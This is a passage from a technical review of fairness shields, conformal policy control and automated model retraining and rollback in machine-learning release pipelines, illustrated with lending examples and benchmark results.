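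The method was tested in two simulated environments. In one, RiverSwim, software learns to swim against a current that affects two groups differently. An earlier method kept the gap between the groups small on the task it had trained on but not on a second, closely related task. The new method kept it small on both. For a lender, the two tasks might be approving loans and setting credit limits. But the new method can use a different policy for each group, which could be illegal in lending.

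#### Overriding unfair decisions

A shield leaves the model unchanged and intervenes in its decisions. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes software that monitors each decision and changes as few as possible to keep a group fairness measure within its limit over a fixed period. Using it does not require knowledge of how the underlying model works.

Suppose the approval gap must be at most ten percentage points over 100 applicants, 50 from each group. The model has approved 30 people in group A and 24 in group B, and only one applicant from group B is left. The shield has to approve this applicant, whatever the risk of default, because otherwise the gap would be 12 points. A similar applicant a day earlier might have been refused. If this applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, the forced loan may also cause the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues described.

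*Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) makes these interventions more gradual. The shield overrides decisions at random, pushing harder towards fairness as the gap grows. With high probability, it keeps the running gap within a tolerated range, and in the long run it brings the gap into a desired range. This avoids a sudden change at the end of the period, but some people still receive a different decision because of their group and when they applied.

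#### Limiting departures from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, combine a new policy with an old one that the user accepts as safe. The combined policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

$$\min\left(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\; \beta\, \pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $\beta$ limits the departure from the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy releases a candidate in 10% of similar situations and otherwise keeps the current model, while the new policy would release it in 60%. With $\beta = 2$, the two terms are 0.2 for releasing and 0.4 for keeping, so the combined policy releases the candidate one third of the time.

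The method chooses $\beta$ using data from the safe policy. It reweights past cases to estimate how much harm the combined policy would do, then increases $\beta$ step by step and stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit. The guarantee allows for a small extra risk if the choice of $\beta$ is sensitive to individual cases. The method limits average harm, whereas a Seldonian algorithm limits the chance of returning a model that breaks the rule.

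A release pipeline may not fit these assumptions. In the formula, an action that the safe policy never takes always has a probability of zero, so a pipeline that has never rolled back a model could not learn to do so. The guarantee also depends on the same kinds of situations recurring. If approvals and refusals change who applies, the old data may no longer describe the people affected by the new policy.

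The experiments covered choosing training data and designing sequences similar to those of biological molecules. In the design task, the share of unusable designs rose above 80% without the method. Using the method to limit that share to somewhat above 60% slightly improved the best design found, probably because the software wasted fewer trials on unusable designs. Caution can therefore help performance as well as safety, although neither experiment involved choosing between models for release.

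### Automated retraining and rollback

Two papers deal more directly with release pipelines. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* tests a system called DARE, which uses a bandit algorithm to decide whether to update a model or wait, but cannot roll back an update. The algorithm's reward is the improvement in the model's performance, minus penalties for computing time and for each update, plus a bonus for waiting when there is little drift.

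The main test replayed 120,000 flight records in order, using a model that predicted whether a flight would arrive more than 15 minutes late. The performance measure was F1, which combines the share of predicted delays that were real with the share of real delays that the model predicted. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Update policy | Share of decisions that led to an update | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Total update time |
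|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ten batches | 9.9% | 0.172 | 0.509 | 2.29 seconds |
| When drift stays high | 11.5% | 0.155 | 0.500 | 1.85 seconds |
| DARE | 1.6% | 0.207 | 0.506 | 0.27 seconds |

DARE had a higher F1 than the fixed schedule and spent 88% less time on updates, a saving of only two seconds. The underlying model was also barely better than guessing. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 of about 0.30, which is higher than the F1 of any policy in the table. The test is therefore weak evidence that DARE would improve a useful model.

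In a separate comparison, the choice of metric strongly affected the pipeline. When the reward was based on accuracy, DARE made an average of 169 updates and reached an F1 of 0.18. With F1 as the reward, it made eight updates and reached 0.23. The software includes an optional penalty for unfairness, but the main test did not use it.

Sadeghian and colleagues' system includes rollback, but it follows prewritten rules and does not learn a policy. It retrains only if it detects drift, has enough labels and finds that accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If it detects drift but the other conditions do not hold, it alerts a person. In the two-stage canary rollout, a retrained model first handles 20% of cases and then all of them.

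No policy was best in every case. When the penalty for retraining was small, either retraining on a fixed schedule or retraining after every drift alarm scored highest, or tied for highest, on all 13 data streams. The more careful system beat both of these policies, and never retraining, on four streams when the penalty fell within a certain range. On one stream, that range was about 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retraining. The system did roll back models on the stream with subtle data corruption, which the researchers had designed to test rollback, but it still scored about 25,800 correct predictions lower than retraining after every alarm.

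Neither system had a limit on harm to people. Both optimised prediction quality against operating costs, and Sadeghian and colleagues leave conditions for separate groups to future work. Under their release rule, a new model replaces the old one only if it does better on the cases where exactly one of them is right, for example by being right in at least 55 out of 100. This rule would usually reject a model that reduced the gap between groups but was no more accurate. The researchers also warn that automatic rollback can go unnoticed and restore a model whose known faults prompted the retraining.

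A lender could change these rules without using reinforcement learning. It could require a minimum true positive rate in every group before releasing a new model or restoring an old one. If no available model met the minimum, the system would alert a person, who could suspend automated decisions.

### How much testing there has been in real pipelines

None of these studies tested safe reinforcement learning in a live release pipeline. The learning methods ran in simulated environments or on design and data-selection tasks, and the two retraining papers replayed recorded data. Sadeghian and colleagues also simulated the canary release. Replayed data cannot show how people would have responded to different decisions, because the later records stay the same whatever the software does.

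The DARE paper describes AMUSE, a system by Chislett and colleagues that learns in a simulated environment when to update a model. Sadeghian and colleagues describe Drift2Act, by Lamaakal and colleagues, which uses a statistical bound on risk to choose among actions including retraining and rollback. Both come closer to a learned or risk-limited release policy, but neither description mentions limits for separate groups of people.

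Learning such a policy from live decisions would be slow. A lender that considers one release a week makes 52 decisions a year, and some of their effects on borrowers take years to appear. In Eaton and colleagues' experiment, the software ran each new policy 500 times to estimate its rewards. A lender cannot repeat a year of lending 500 times, so it would have to do most of the learning in a simulator. The policy could fail if real applicants responded differently from simulated ones, for example by giving up after one refusal instead of three. The lender should test a policy under several plausible assumptions about applicants and reject it if it causes serious harm under any of them.
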